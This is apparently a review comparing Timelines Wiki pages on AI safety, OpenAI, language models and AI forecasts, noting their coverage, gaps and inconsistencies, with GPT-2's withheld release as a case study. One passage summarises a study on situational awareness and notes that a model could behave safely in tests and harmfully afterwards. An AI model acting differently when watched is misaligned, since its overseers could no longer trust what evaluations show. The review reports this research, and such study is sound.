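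The OpenAI page connects the two groups. The language model page links to it, and so does Rice's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, where it appears beside the pages of three safety organizations. That grouping fits OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit laboratory with safety among its stated aims, though it may look odd now.

### The timeline of AI safety

Issa Rice wrote the first version of the safety page, and Vipul Naik later expanded it considerably. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists the page as Rice (2017), *Timeline of AI safety*, dated 25 July 2017. Many of the page's oldest references have retrieval dates in June and July 2017, which is consistent with that date.

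The bibliography entry also quotes a notice that the timeline has focused coverage only until November 2022 and probably misses important developments after that. The notice, which may no longer be on the page, is now only partly true. In the copy of 21 May 2026, Timelines Wiki has about 300 rows on AI safety, from a folk tale about a golem to an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 28 May 2025. There are 28 rows each for 2022 and 2023, but only five for 2024, none of them later than May, and 11 for 2025. The summary by year also stops at 2023, so the end of that year is a better estimate of when the focused coverage ended.

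The notice still applies to funding, however. About 60 rows are labeled "Funding", and the last is from 15 November 2022, when the foundation Open Philanthropy offered help to people who had lost grants in the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The editors aim to include most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants but warn that recent ones may be missing. A reader who overlooks the warning could conclude that AI safety funding stopped when FTX collapsed.

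The other inclusion rules are fairly loose. The editors try to record the launch of every AI safety organization, and to cover fiction and scientific speculation from before 2000 as fully as possible. For later years, they include commentary that was notable or changed the discussion in particular communities.

The safety page also fills some gaps in the history of language models, including the launch of ChatGPT and the correct date for GPT-4. Its row for GPT-3 describes what people built with the model in the first two months and what it did badly, such as arithmetic and recognizing nonsense questions.

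The safety page is also better at connecting releases with their consequences. According to its row for GPT-4, the release probably helped prompt the Future of Life Institute's open letter eight days later, which called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. The letter eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Neither the letter nor the first international AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, has a row on the language model page. But the GPT-4 row is the last of the four labeled "AI advance", so the safety page does not fill in the missing launches of o1 and GPT-5.

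### The timeline of OpenAI

The OpenAI page is much longer than any of the technical timelines. The copy of 14 June 2026 has about 269,000 characters, nearly three times as many as the artificial intelligence page. Timelines Wiki gives these rules for what goes into it:

- Editors include most of OpenAI's blog posts, its product releases and its partnerships.
- They include staff changes only for people who significantly influenced OpenAI, or whose departure mattered to the wider field.
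- They leave out minor changes among donors and advisers.
- They keep many of the research papers on the talk page instead of in the main table.

The last rule matters most to readers interested in the technology. The main table is a history of the company, so someone looking for a particular paper should also check the talk page.

The rows labeled "Team discussion" summarize emails among OpenAI's leaders and have no equivalent on the technical pages. In November 2015, for example, Sam Altman proposed rules requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that could endanger humanity. The row on AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol gives the correct score and adds, from the emails, that DeepMind's success led Elon Musk and others at OpenAI to press for faster hiring and higher pay.

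Three of the OpenAI page's rows on the years before the organization's launch are nearly identical to rows on the safety page. For example, both pages say that Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in October 2014, and the OpenAI page adds only that he later became co-chair. Somebody evidently copied these rows from one page to the other, so neither page independently confirms the other on these events.

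The summaries at the top of the OpenAI page need more care. The summary by year lists a move to a for-profit model in both 2019 and 2023. The safety page lists only the first, the creation of a "capped-profit" company in March 2019. The OpenAI page's opening lines also describe the company's for-profit arm as a limited partnership, although it has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025.

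### Safety events on the technical pages

The technical timelines contain some scattered safety history. The artificial intelligence page includes the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, which has no row on the safety page. It also includes a 2008 call for "friendly AI" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, although the safety page lists his "Creating Friendly AI" as published in June 2001.

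The two pages also share some early events but describe them differently. The artificial intelligence page presents the play *R.U.R.* mainly as the origin of the word "robot" and mentions that the artificial workers turn on their creators. The safety page adds that the rebellion ends in human extinction. The first page dates the play to 1921 and the second to 1920, but both dates are defensible because the play was published before it premiered.

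The language model page lists two important pieces of safety research that the safety page lacks. The first is a paper from 12 April 2022 on training a "helpful and harmless" assistant with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the assistant is trained to score well with that model. Timelines Wiki reports that the training improved results on almost all the language tests and did not interfere with specialized skills such as programming.

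The row also includes the finding that the assistant's score rose in proportion to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far training had moved the model from its starting point. Doubling the gain in score therefore meant quadrupling the divergence. The row has the label "Programming/training" and omits that the paper came from Anthropic, so a reader looking for the origins of Claude could easily miss it.

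The second is a study from 9 September 2023 on "situational awareness", a model's ability to recognize whether it is being tested or is already in public use. A model with this ability could behave safely in tests and harmfully afterwards. The researchers, one of them from OpenAI, tested whether models could use facts from training that do not appear in the prompt, a simpler skill that they thought would come first. They concluded that the models of the time were some way from situational awareness. The wiki labels this row "Impact", although it describes an experiment rather than any effect on society.

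Papers like these may be missing from the safety page because its editors found technical research hard to judge. In the page's notes on missing material, one editor suggests adding work by the researcher Abram Demski but admits, "I don't know enough to decide which things are most important". The page covers organizations, grants and public arguments much better than experiments, so the technical pages are a useful supplement.

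The reverse is also true. The language model page's row for Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentions that the model stayed at "ASL-2", without explaining the term. The explanation is on the safety page, in a September 2023 row about policies that tie the release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a category in Anthropic's version of such a policy.

### GPT-2 across four pages

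GPT-2 is a good test of how the pages fit together because it was both a technical advance and the subject of a safety dispute. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 but held back the full version, which led to the dispute.

| Page | Where GPT-2 appears | What the reader learns about its release |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | One sentence, with no source | OpenAI released it on 14 February 2019 |
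| Language models | The summary and a few comparisons | It was one of the models behind the rise of LLMs from 2019 |
| OpenAI | The summary for 2019–2021 | OpenAI began to restrict access to its models in these years |
| AI safety | Rows for 14 February and 12 June 2019 | OpenAI withheld the model, causing controversy |

Someone who read only the transformers page would get the wrong idea, because "releases" suggests that anyone could download the full GPT-2 model. The page does give a clue to GPT-2's size in its row for Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which had 8.3 billion parameters and was 5.6 times as large. That implies about 1.5 billion parameters for GPT-2.

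The safety page has the best account of the GPT-2 dispute, with both rows filed under "Disclosure norms". The June row covers Connor Leahy, a programmer who had made his own copy of GPT-2 and planned to release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, who argued that the field needed accepted safety norms before somebody built something truly dangerous. But the page omits the end of the dispute, when OpenAI released the full model in November 2019.

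According to Timelines Wiki's OpenAI page, Musk approved a statement for *Wired* magazine in March 2016 that OpenAI might eventually withhold dangerous technology. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 was therefore consistent with a position its leaders had held for three years. The language model page has a row for GROVER, a similar model that could write convincing fake news. In May 2019, GROVER's developers also held back its larger versions, while arguing that publicly releasing strong text generators would make fake news easier to detect. The row compares GROVER with GPT-2 but does not mention that OpenAI had made a similar choice three months earlier.

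### The timeline of AI timelines

In AI safety, "AI timelines" are forecasts of when AI will reach or surpass human abilities. Timelines Wiki collects them in its *Timeline of AI timelines*, which has a table of 20 rows in the copy of 3 May 2026. The first row is Alan Turing's 1950 prediction about computers in the year 2000, and the last is Musk's prediction on 29 November 2023 that AI would surpass the smartest human within three years. The summary table at the top of the page is empty. The page credits Sebastian with its first version.

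The main table has a column for the predicted year, but the years are not comparable. Four of the rows come from one 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which asked when machines would be able to do human jobs as well as people:

| Group | Chance that machines will match people | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 10% | 2026 |
| Non-experts | 90% | 2060 |
| AI experts | 90% | 2109 |
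| Robotics experts | 90% | 2118 |

The non-experts gave only a 10% chance by 2026, but sorting the column puts that year near the top as if it were a normal prediction. It is more useful to compare the 90% figures, where the non-experts' date is about half a century earlier than those of both expert groups. Other surveys on the page give the year for a 50% chance, such as 2040 in a 2012–2013 survey and 2059 in one from 2022.

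The safety page is a better source for recent forecasts than the forecasting page. It lists a widely cited 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a survey published in January 2024 in which researchers expected human-level performance one to five decades sooner than in the 2022 survey, and *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027. The forecasting page has none of these, although its editors' notes include a suggestion to copy rows from the safety, machine learning and artificial intelligence timelines.
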